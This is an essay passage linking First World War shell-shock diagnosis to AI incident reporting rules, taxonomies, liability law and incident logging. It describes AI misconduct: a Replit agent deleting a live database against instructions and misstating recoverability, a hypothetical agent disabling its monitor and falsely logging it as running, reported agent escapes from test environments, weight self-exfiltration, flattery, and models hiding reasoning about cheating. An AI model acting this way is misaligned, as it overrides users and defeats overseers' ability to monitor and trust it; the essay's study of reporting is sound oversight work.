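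Tests of the spinal fluid were no more decisive. Mott's abstract reports blood in the fluid of patients with organic changes, but Myers noted that emotion alone could raise the fluid's pressure and protein content.

A man's diagnosis could still determine where he was treated. Myers had met expert neurologists who diagnosed a "reflex" disorder, regarded it from then on as organic, and refused the patient a place in a special hospital for functional cases. Yet he had never seen psychological treatment, sometimes combined with manipulation under an anaesthetic, fail to cure a paralysis or contracture of this type.

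### What a missing lesion or a nearby explosion can prove

Doctors on the psychological side tended to assume that if they saw no lesion, there was none. Wilson (1918), in *Concussion Injuries to the Visual Apparatus*, warned against this. He cited experiments in which a feeble blow to an exposed spinal cord caused a surprising amount of tissue damage, and suggested that "functional" symptoms might come from very slight organic changes. After the war, the surgeon Wilfred Trotter made a similar case about civilian head injuries. According to *The Place of Post-Traumatic Amnesia in the Assessment of Blunt Head Trauma*, a history of British neurology, he thought headaches after a concussion could come from damage doctors could not observe.

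A negative examination is evidence only against injuries it could have detected. The 1922 committee gave a burst eardrum as an example of organic injury, but an intact eardrum is weak evidence that there was none. Cernak (2017), in *Understanding blast-induced neurotrauma*, reports that burst eardrums were rare among casualties of explosions in Iraq, and that an intact eardrum did not rule out other serious blast injuries.

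Trotter's and Wilson's suggestion is also risky, because anyone can propose damage too small to see. If no observation could count against such damage, it explains every case equally well. The suggestion justifies leaving a diagnosis open and looking for better tests, but not recording a physical injury.

The usual mistake in diagnosing physical injury was to assume that if a shell had exploded near a man, it had caused his breakdown. As an invented example, suppose that in one month 400 men in a battalion of 1,000 come close to a bursting shell, and 20 of them (5 per cent) break down. Of the other 600, 18 (3 per cent) break down. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 12 of the 400 would have broken down anyway, so the explosions caused roughly eight of the 20 cases. The rule of late 1915 would have labelled all 20 men as wounded, though nobody could have identified the eight cases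 caused by explosions or known how the explosions had caused them.

The Army could not have done this calculation, because doctors recorded explosions, if at all, only for the men who broke down. Wiltshire's count of explosions among his patients cannot show how much the shells contributed without the same count for healthy men in the same trenches. The groups being compared would also have differed in other ways, because the men under the heaviest fire probably slept least and saw the most deaths.

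*Exploring the Convergence* describes a third mistake, in which doctors reason backward from symptoms to event. Diagnosing either concussion or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires a past event, but the event is rarely documented, so doctors often rely on what the patient remembers months or years later. If the patient has the right symptoms, doctors may assume that the event must have happened, and then cite it as the cause of the symptoms.

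AI incident reports can become circular in the same way. In the invented clinic, a writer might know that faulty calendar code has produced false confirmations before. When another appears, the writer assumes that the code failed again and enters "calendar fault" as the cause. The next writer then has one more recorded case to support the same assumption.

### Blast research since 2009

Modern researchers have scans, blood tests and tissue stains that Mott lacked. They have found better evidence that blast can injure the brain, and that symptoms are a poor guide to whether it has.

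Shively, Horkayne-Szakaly and colleagues, in *Characterisation of interface astroglial scarring in the human brain after blast exposure* (2016), examined brain tissue from 21 dead men for scars formed by astrocytes, cells that support and protect nerve cells. Eight of the men had served in the military, of whom five had a history of blast exposure and three had died soon after a severe blast. Of the 13 civilians, five had old injuries from impacts, five had used opiates and three had no known neurological disorder. All five men with a history of blast exposure had prominent scarring where brain tissue meets fluid and where grey matter meets white. The three who had died soon after a blast had early scarring in the same places, and none of the civilians had any.

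A split this clean is unlikely to be chance, but blast was not the only difference between the groups. The men with scars had all been in the military, while the men without them were all civilians. The five with a history of blast had also all been diagnosed with PTSD. The researchers would have needed veterans with PTSD but no history of blast to separate the effects of blast from those of the rest of military life.

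Caroline Alexander reported the findings in National Geographic under the headline *'Shell Shock'—The 100-Year Mystery May Now Be Solved* (2016). A specialist quoted by Technology Networks was more careful, and warned against treating any one kind of damage as unique to blast based on a small, mixed set of cases.

The caution was justified. *Interface astrogliosis in contact sport head impacts and military blast exposure* (Babcock, Abdolmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) compared brain tissue from 50 donors: ten veterans exposed to blast, 33 American football players with no blast exposure and seven controls. The study measured a protein that astrocytes produce in larger amounts after injury. Both veterans and football players had a stronger signal than the controls where grey matter meets white matter in the front of the brain, but several of the injured groups had a weaker signal at the brain's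 surface. Most of the veterans had also played sports, including some contact sports, so they may have had both kinds of injury. The football players' results nevertheless show that at least part of the pattern that Shively and colleagues found can arise without an explosion.

Studies of living soldiers show how much the two conditions overlap. *Exploring the Convergence* summarises a survey of more than 2,500 US infantry soldiers three to four months after they returned from Iraq.

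| What the soldier reported | Share who met the criteria for PTSD |
|---|---|
| An injury with loss of consciousness | 44% |
| An injury with an altered mental state, such as feeling dazed | 27% |
| Another injury | 16% |
| No injury | 9% |

The soldiers most likely to have had a concussion were also the most likely to have PTSD. Once the researchers adjusted for PTSD and depression, concussion explained none of the remaining differences in physical health, except for headache. The concussions may still have done lasting harm. In another study in the review, a concussion in combat roughly doubled the risk of PTSD. If concussion makes PTSD more likely, adjusting for PTSD also removes part of the effect of the concussion.

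The review also describes a British study of troops sent to Iraq. Symptoms that doctors associate with concussion were common, but they were linked as closely to experiences such as helping the wounded as to blast. Some evidence points the other way. A study summarised in *Managing traumatic brain injury secondary to explosions* compared patients injured by explosive munitions, all of whom had wounds to the arms or legs, with patients who had no blast injury. A year later, 30 per cent of the 665 blast patients had lasting symptoms of a nervous-system disorder, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

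The latest work deals mostly with repeated exposure to blast, much of it from soldiers' own weapons and training. *Health Outcomes of U.S. Active Component Service Members* (Gildehaus, Skellington and colleagues, 2026) compared 831,050 people in military jobs with a high risk of blast with 2,229,594 who had never held such a job. After adjustment for age, rank, deployment and other differences, new diagnoses of traumatic brain injury were 43 per cent more frequent in the high-risk group, and hearing injury from noise was 39 per cent more frequent. Depression and anxiety were 6 per cent less frequent, and insomnia was about as frequent in both groups.

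The study covered three million people, so its design is a bigger concern than chance. Gildehaus and colleagues used a person's job as a stand-in for blast exposure and had no individual measurements. Infantry soldiers also fall, crash vehicles and fight, all of which can injure the brain. People who chose combat jobs and were accepted for them may have been less prone to depression to begin with.

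Smaller studies have looked for a physical trace of blast in living soldiers, but their results are not very consistent. *Tau-PET imaging and blood biomarkers reveal early tauopathy in special operations forces*, published in March 2026, compared 25 Canadian special-forces soldiers, who had each worked with explosives for at least 16 years, to ten other members of the Canadian forces. On brain scans, the special-forces soldiers had a stronger signal for tau, a protein that builds up in several brain diseases.

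Tseng, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 28 American special-operations soldiers in *Tau biomarkers in Special Operations Forces with repeated blast exposure*. Those with more tau in the blood had a stronger tau signal in brain areas involved in memory and were slower on one memory test. But the study had no control group and did not correct for multiple comparisons. An earlier pilot study of 30 participants in the same programme found no relation between total blast exposure and tau in either blood or brain. Similarly, *Neuroinflammation at the gray-white matter interface* (2024) found a raised signal for inflammation in five of 27 special-forces soldiers, but their total blast exposure was no different from that of the other 22.

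This research cannot establish what was wrong with a man who fell ill in 1916. Its subjects used different equipment and faced different weapons, and Cernak points out that the blast injuries of the First World War differed greatly from those of Iraq, partly because the explosives were different. A special-forces soldier exposed to controlled detonations over 16 years is also a poor comparison for a private who had spent a few months in a trench. The research does, however, change how much weight some wartime arguments deserve. Blast can plausibly leave damage that no hospital examination in 1917 would have found, which weakens Dillon's point about the missing evidence. But blast does not explain why men broke down far from any shell, and there may have been many of them.

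### The Purple Heart and the attack on Al Asad

The United States still draws a line much like the British Army's. Its Purple Heart medal goes to service members wounded or killed by an enemy. Under the US Army's regulation on awards, a concussion from an enemy explosion qualifies if the soldier lost consciousness, or if continuing symptoms or impaired brain function prevented a return to full duty for more than 48 hours. The medical record has to support the claim. The regulation excludes PTSD. In 2009, the Pentagon reasoned that the medal was for wounds that an enemy inflicts from outside, whereas PTSD was a secondary effect of living through a traumatic event.

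This rule is better than the 1915 rule because it requires a recorded effect of a stated severity as well as being near the explosion. But a concussion, acute stress or both can keep a soldier off duty for three days with headaches, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, and the doctor has to decide which was the cause.

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad air base in Iraq, where American troops were stationed. Eleven struck the base. Most of the troops had taken shelter after a warning, and nobody died. President Trump announced that no Americans had been harmed. Eight days later the military said it had flown 11 service members out of Iraq with concussion symptoms. Asked about the injuries on 22 January, Trump said he had heard that the troops had headaches and did not consider these very serious. The reported number of brain injuries rose to 34 on 24 January, 64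 by the end of the month and 109 on 10 February, before settling at 110.

The first report was a case of "no lesion seen". In the hours after the attack, commanders could see that nobody was dead or visibly wounded. They could not count concussions the same way, because a concussion may become apparent only days later, when a soldier has trouble reading or sleeping. The Pentagon explained that units had to report an injury to Washington at once only if it threatened life, limb or eyesight. An accurate report that there were no such injuries thus became a public statement that nobody had been hurt, which was wrong. "No injuries reported so far; screening for concussion not complete" would have been true on 8 January and needed no later correction.

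At Al Asad, exposure to the blasts was easier to establish than it often was in the trenches, because everyone knew when the missiles had landed and which side had fired them. The diagnoses still took more than six weeks. Doctors might also have attributed too much to the missiles, blaming them for headaches and sleepless nights that were due to stress or that a soldier had already had in December.

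The Purple Hearts took longer. The military approved 29 in the spring of 2020. After CBS News reported that many other soldiers with brain injuries had received nothing, the Army reviewed their cases and approved 39 more in December 2021, though nothing about the missile attack or their injuries had changed. A soldier who had sheltered in the same bunker and developed PTSD could not receive the medal for it, though all five long-term blast cases in which Shively and colleagues found scarring had been diagnosed with PTSD.

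## What present AI reporting rules ask about cause

Whether a soldier receives a Purple Heart depends on what caused the injury. Laws on AI incidents differ in how much reporting depends on cause. The European Union's rules start from the harm and leave most questions about cause for a later report. Under California's and New York's laws, a company sometimes has to decide whether a model deceived it before it can tell whether it must report an incident.

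### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if the system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

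A provider may have to report an incident before it is certain of the cause. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, it must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspecting a causal link is enough, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several member states. A provider that does not have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

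Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A provider can apply this test without knowing why the system failed. The guidance also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, alongside downtime and misclassification. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by saying that the behaviour emerged in training.

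It may be able to escape by blaming the user. The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Yet one of its own examples of indirect harm is a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. If the provider writes that the system underestimated the risk, the incident is reportable. If it writes that the doctor trusted the score without checking, it has an argument for reporting nothing, although both statements may be true of the same patient. (When the system is itself a medical device, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, and other harm falls under the rules for medical devices.)

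The reporting deadline also gives providers some leeway. It runs from when the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident", which is defined as an event that an AI system led to. A provider that still blames something else could therefore say that it is not yet aware of one. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), at least makes the delay visible, because it has separate boxes for the date of detection and the date on which the company realised that the incident was reportable.

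The form has tick-boxes for the type of harm but none for the type of cause. The provider describes "likely causality" in a free-text box and gives possible root causes only in the final report. It can also close a case as "non-reportable" with a written reason, so if it reports early and later finds an innocent explanation, the record shows both. But the form doesn't distinguish between a cause that an engineer has verified and one that somebody suspects.

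For now the duty has little practical effect. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and a law of July 2026 postponed the rules that define them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces that law, these rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Most systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

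The same law changed who receives some of the reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office also gained the power to carry out remote and on-site inspections, which would let it check a company's account of the cause against the company's records.

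### The code for general-purpose models

A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers can meet it by following a code of practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may comply another way.

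The code's triggers are again harms, with the addition of serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the text that Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, a developer must report such a breach within five days, including "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and self-exfiltration means that the model copied them out itself. The brackets around "self" help whoever files the report, because the duty is the same whether a thief or the model took the weights. The developer has two days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm.

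The first report must give the chain of events, but the "root cause analysis" can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A developer with good logs could supply most of that without explaining why the model responded as it did. If it lacks some of the information, it must record the gap. The code comes closest of all these schemes to allowing "undetermined" as an honest answer.

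There is a dispute over how far these duties apply to a company's internal testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

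The AI Act's research exemption, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which fits poorly with a model that a company means to sell. Another clause helps companies more because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A company whose agent acted in the real world could argue that the agent got there by accident and that it never intended to test there.

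ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, however, shows that the duty was meant to cover serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". The code also refers to the "entire model lifecycle". A recital only explains a law, and the code is voluntary, so neither settles whether the duty covers development. But it would be odd to exclude development when the recital explaining the duty includes it, particularly when the damage was to somebody else's computers.

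### State laws in America and the OECD's framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three types of incident involve harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
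- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- "loss of control" of a model causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining type, which requires no harm, is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" in the law broadly means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

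The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report must include the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The law does not require a root cause analysis. A developer may therefore have to form a view on how the incident happened to decide whether to report it, but need not show the investigation behind that view.

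Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who could read developers' decisions not to report would see cases that never reach a regulator.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had a reporting trigger that depended less on judging the model's methods. It would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"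 if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An engineer could usually check a log to see whether a user had requested the behavior. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Under the 2025 bill, the 72 hours began once the developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The governor's announcement on signing the act instead described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. The second wording gives a company more time if it investigates slowly, so anyone filing in New York should check which one the final text uses.

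The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cannot compel reports, but its paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers governments a shared list of 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. One of the seven is how the AI system relates to the incident. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Reporters may tick several, or tick "other" and explain.

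| Scheme | What triggers a report | What the reporter states about cause | Certainty needed | Who decides first, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm that a high-risk system led to | Likely causality at first, possible root causes at the end | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link; suspicion for a death | The provider; 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach that a model led to | Chain of events at first, root cause analysis at the end | Suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" | The developer; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
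| California SB 53 (Illinois's SB 315 is similar) | Listed harms, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Why the event qualifies | Discovery of an incident | The developer; in California 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", much as in California | Why the event qualifies | Reasonable belief, in the 2025 bill | The developer; 72 hours |
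| OECD framework | Any AI incident or hazard | One or more listed links between system and incident | None stated | Anyone who submits a report; no deadline |

### When a different cause changes the duty

Suppose a developer finds that one of its coding agents ran for six hours with its monitoring software off. Nobody was hurt. A faulty update may have stopped the monitor. The agent may have shut it down to free memory for its task, as it might have shut down any other program. Or the agent may have shut it down and then falsely recorded in the log that the monitor was still running.

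Under California's law, only the third explanation looks like the use of "deceptive techniques", and the developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the log is incomplete, engineers may be unable to tell the second explanation from the third, and the law sets no threshold for how strong a suspicion must be before it counts as a discovery. A developer that candidly writes "agent concealed the outage" may have 15 days to report it, but has no duty to report if it writes "monitoring outage caused by resource conflict" instead. The EU code would not require a report under any of the three explanations, because no serious harm followed.

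"Loss of control" causes a similar problem because SB 53 does not define it. If an agent deletes a hospital's records and a patient dies, the developer could call it a loss of control or say that the agent did exactly what its faulty permissions allowed. The choice of description would matter much less under Article 73, because a patient has died and the system probably contributed. The provider would still have to show that the system was high-risk and that user error was not to blame, but not what happened inside the model.

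Regulators have good reason to use triggers that depend on mechanism, because if they hear about deception only after somebody has died, they have missed the warnings. An Army doctor could wait for a shell to burst, but a regulator would like to know about a model that defeats its monitoring while the consequences are still small. These triggers are weak because the company holds the evidence and benefits from the milder description. A trigger based on an observable event, such as monitoring that stopped but was still logged as running, would keep most of the early warning and leave less to the company's interpretation.

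The EU code already defines deception partly this way. The glossary definition covers model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", whether or not anyone can show that the model was pursuing a goal. The clinic's booking assistant might meet that definition if it regularly told patients that failed bookings had succeeded. But the code uses the definition to assess risks, and deception alone does not trigger an incident report.

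In the OECD's framework, the cause of an incident affects how it is counted in the statistics. Perset and colleagues class human error as an "indirect" involvement of the AI, and their example is a data scientist who trains a system on flawed data. Flawed training data can also be a technical fault, and a reporter who knows only that the system gave a wrong answer would probably tick "direct cause". As investigators learn more, the case could move from direct to indirect even though the system's part in the harm is the same. The list also has no option for an unknown cause, so somebody who knows only about the harm has to choose "other" or guess, and reporters are not asked how confident they are.

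### Two taxonomies and a deleted database

Researchers who study many incidents at once have built their own categories for cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor set it out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. The annotator labels each answer "known" if the available reports support it, or "potential" if they inferred it from expertise.

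This separation is the closest current practice comes to a cause status field, because it lets an expert suggest a likely failure without presenting it as established. But "known" here means that public reports support the answer, and those reports may repeat a company's first explanation. An answer can be marked "known" even if nobody has removed the supposed fault and checked whether the failure stopped.

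*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts risks described in published documents. Its three causal fields record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The first version attributed 51 per cent of 777 risks to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans. Those shares reflect how experts write about risk and cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems or people cause actual incidents.

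A case from July 2025 shows how the two taxonomies apply to a real event. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no further changes, and it wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. The event, which has an entry in the AI Incident Database, could be classified as follows.

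| Field | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures: goal | Known: writing and running software | The purpose of the product |
| Technology | Known: a language model that can use tools | The company's description |
| Technical failure | Known: nothing stopped the agent from deleting live data | The deletion and the company's remedy |
| Technical failure | Potential: a tendency to disregard instructions | Inferred from one conversation |
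| AI Risk Repository: who or what acted | AI | The agent issued the command |
| Intent | Unintentional | Deleting the data was no part of the user's goal |
| Timing | After deployment | A customer was using the product |

Two of these answers could easily have been different. An annotator who blamed the engineers for giving the agent access to live data would put "human" in the repository's first field. The answer on intent depends on whose goal the annotator considers, since the agent did issue a command that normally deletes data. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe what appears to be the same case as an AI "accidentally" deleting a company's code, and "accidentally" is already a judgement about intent.

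The data loss can be attributed to a technical fault, the missing barrier, because a barrier would have saved the data. But the missing barrier does not explain why the agent ignored an instruction to change nothing. Even with a barrier in place, the agent might ignore the same instruction and damage something else. A report that gave the missing barrier as "the cause" would explain the harm but not the behaviour, so its writer has to say which of the two the stated cause is meant to explain.

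### What the cause decides in court

The rules on what a company must tell a regulator are separate from the liability rules on whether it must pay an injured person. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes the liability rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without being careless, and a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

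That is broader than a technical fault, so a claimant does not have to identify a bad line of code or a batch of mislabelled training examples. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer that reports "emergent behaviour" to suggest that nobody is responsible would therefore gain little in a European court.

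The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume a defect or causal link in some cases. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If a defect, a causal link or both are excessively difficult to prove, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume them if the injured person shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

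In the clinic example, the patient could show the message confirming the scan, the empty calendar and medical evidence that the three-week delay made her illness worse. She could not show whether the calendar code or the model had produced the false confirmation. If the court found this excessively difficult for her to prove, she would need to persuade it only that a defect was likely, and under either explanation the assistant had confirmed bookings that did not exist. The developer could use the calendar's reply in its defence, if anyone had kept it. From 1917, a soldier lost the W label if his unit could not confirm the explosion, whereas under the directive missing evidence can count against the manufacturer.

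Manufacturers have a defence when the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. It depends on whether anyone could have discovered that the product was unsafe, not whether anyone could explain why. If a test of 50 requests would have produced four false confirmations, the developer could have discovered the danger without knowing its cause. Writing "cause undetermined" in an incident report would therefore do little to support this defence.

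### Developers' objections

Developers have understandable reasons to dislike questions about cause. An engineer who writes "probable cause: mislabelled training data" ten days after an injury may be wrong, and the injured person's lawyers may quote the sentence for years. The company's own lawyers will therefore advise it to write as little as possible. A detailed account may also reveal trade secrets or show an attacker how to repeat the failure.

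Regulators have tried to meet the first objection with disclaimers. The EU's draft form ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's template for general-purpose models includes a similar assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These assurances help only partly, because a claimant who obtains the facts in a report could still use them as evidence.

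Wei and Heim trace the problem to the purpose of the reporting system. They reviewed nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, and describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its policy goal, which is either learning about safety or holding companies accountable;
- who submits and who receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents;
- how far the risk must have materialised, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
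- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- how far it protects the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing information or ordering an audit.

Cause is not among the seven choices, and Wei and Heim define incidents by their effects. But the first choice, whether a system is meant for learning or accountability, strongly influences what people will write about cause. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both goals because the two call for opposite designs. A company has a reason not to be candid if the agency that receives its report can also impose fines. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems. The EU's draft guidance instead gives early warning and accountability as aims of the same duty, so companies may be cautious when they fill in its free-text box for causes.

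With separate systems, a company could put its honest analysis into a confidential channel and send the regulator the bare minimum. For serious harm, the better reply to developers is to let them write "suspected" or "undetermined" and list the evidence they hold. A lawyer will find it easier to approve "we suspect the update and have not yet tested it" than a confident cause that may later prove false. Trade secrets are a reason to limit who reads the report, as California does by exempting incident reports from its public records law, but not to leave out the cause.

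Developers could also fairly say that others sometimes know more about an incident than they do. The deployer may hold the only record of the conversation that led to the harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air-traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7 per cent from other sources. The EU code requires developers to make it easy for users, and for businesses that build on their models, to report incidents. In the clinic's case, the patient's screenshot and the clinic's records might reveal more about the false confirmation than anything the model's developer holds.

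## Recording exposure before anyone decides the cause

The clinic's records can help an investigator only if they still exist. Companies delete logs on a schedule, replace models and edit settings, often before an injured person has complained. Whoever handles an incident should therefore start by saving the exposure, meaning the recorded circumstances that could have caused the failure, even if nobody knows yet which ones mattered.

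The exposure record should contain no opinions about cause. It can say "An engineer updated the calendar code at 18:00 on Monday", but "The update broke the bookings" belongs in a separate field, with the date and the name of the person who thinks so. Careless wording can also introduce an opinion. A clerk who writes that the assistant "ignored the rejection" has assumed that the rejection reached it. It is safer to copy out the calendar's reply, the message the assistant received and what it then told the patient.

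### The fields and the reasons for them

| Field | What to save | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The model the software requested and the one the provider reported | Another version may behave differently |
| System prompt | The full text of the developer's or deployer's standing instructions | One changed line can affect every conversation |
| User input | The exact messages and files, including earlier ones | A paraphrase can lose the ambiguity that led to the failure |
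| Retrieved documents | The text the model received, with its source and date | The original may change, or may contain planted instructions |
| Tools and permissions | The tools available, their versions, and the account and access rights in use | An action may have been possible only because somebody granted too much access |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness, such as temperature and seed | They affect how much the output varies between identical requests |
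| Hardware or serving route | The provider, region and type of server that handled the request | A fault on one route looks random if nobody knows which requests took it |
| Recent changes | The date and time of each change to the model, prompts, code, data or permissions | Each change is a possible cause to test |
| Written reasoning | Any reasoning the model wrote before it answered or acted, word for word | It may contain a plan or a mistaken assumption |
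| Actions taken | Each tool call, the reply, and the state of the tool before and after | The model's own account of its actions may be wrong |

Most of these fields also appear in a framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and calendars. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, listed possible causes of a failure and worked out what an investigator would need to check each one. They sort the causes into three kinds:

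- system factors, such as training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the "scaffolding", the code that connects a model to its users and tools;
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with false information;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks an input, misinterprets it, chooses badly or carries out an action incorrectly.

Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. They also treat these errors as results of the other two kinds of factor. If the clinic's assistant received a rejection from the calendar and confirmed the booking anyway, "misinterpreted the calendar's reply" would describe the failure without explaining it.

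Two of their examples show how far a record can help to establish the cause of a failure. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced the behaviour to a change in the system prompt, though the conversations alone might have suggested that it came from training. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full records of its own changes but still could not be sure of the cause. It thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to produce the flattery.

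Software that requests a model by name may not get the same model every time, so the auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the name requested and the name the provider reports. Even the reported name may not identify the exact version. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a "black-box recorder" for agents, notes that model weights and routing change without notice. A deployer can at least save the reported name and the exact time, and the provider may be able to match them to a version.

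In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when somebody has attacked an agent. They warn that manipulated text may exist only briefly, so a link to a web page is a poor substitute for a copy of what the model received. They also want reports to distinguish the tools an agent could use from those it used, and the independence its designers intended from the independence it had in practice. If the clinic's staff were meant to approve every booking but had stopped checking, the record should include both facts.

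An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that intent often appears in the reasoning before it appears in the agent's actions. According to *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), without traces of how an agent reached a decision, it is hard to tell afterwards whether an attacker planted an instruction or the agent went wrong by itself. But the reasoning a model writes does not always match the process that produced its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. So an investigator who finds no plan to deceive in the reasoning can't conclude that the model did not deceive anyone.

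### Automatic capture and human notes

People under pressure leave forms blank, as the Army's doctors did, so software should fill in as much of the record as it can. Automatic recording adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a program that checks and records each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

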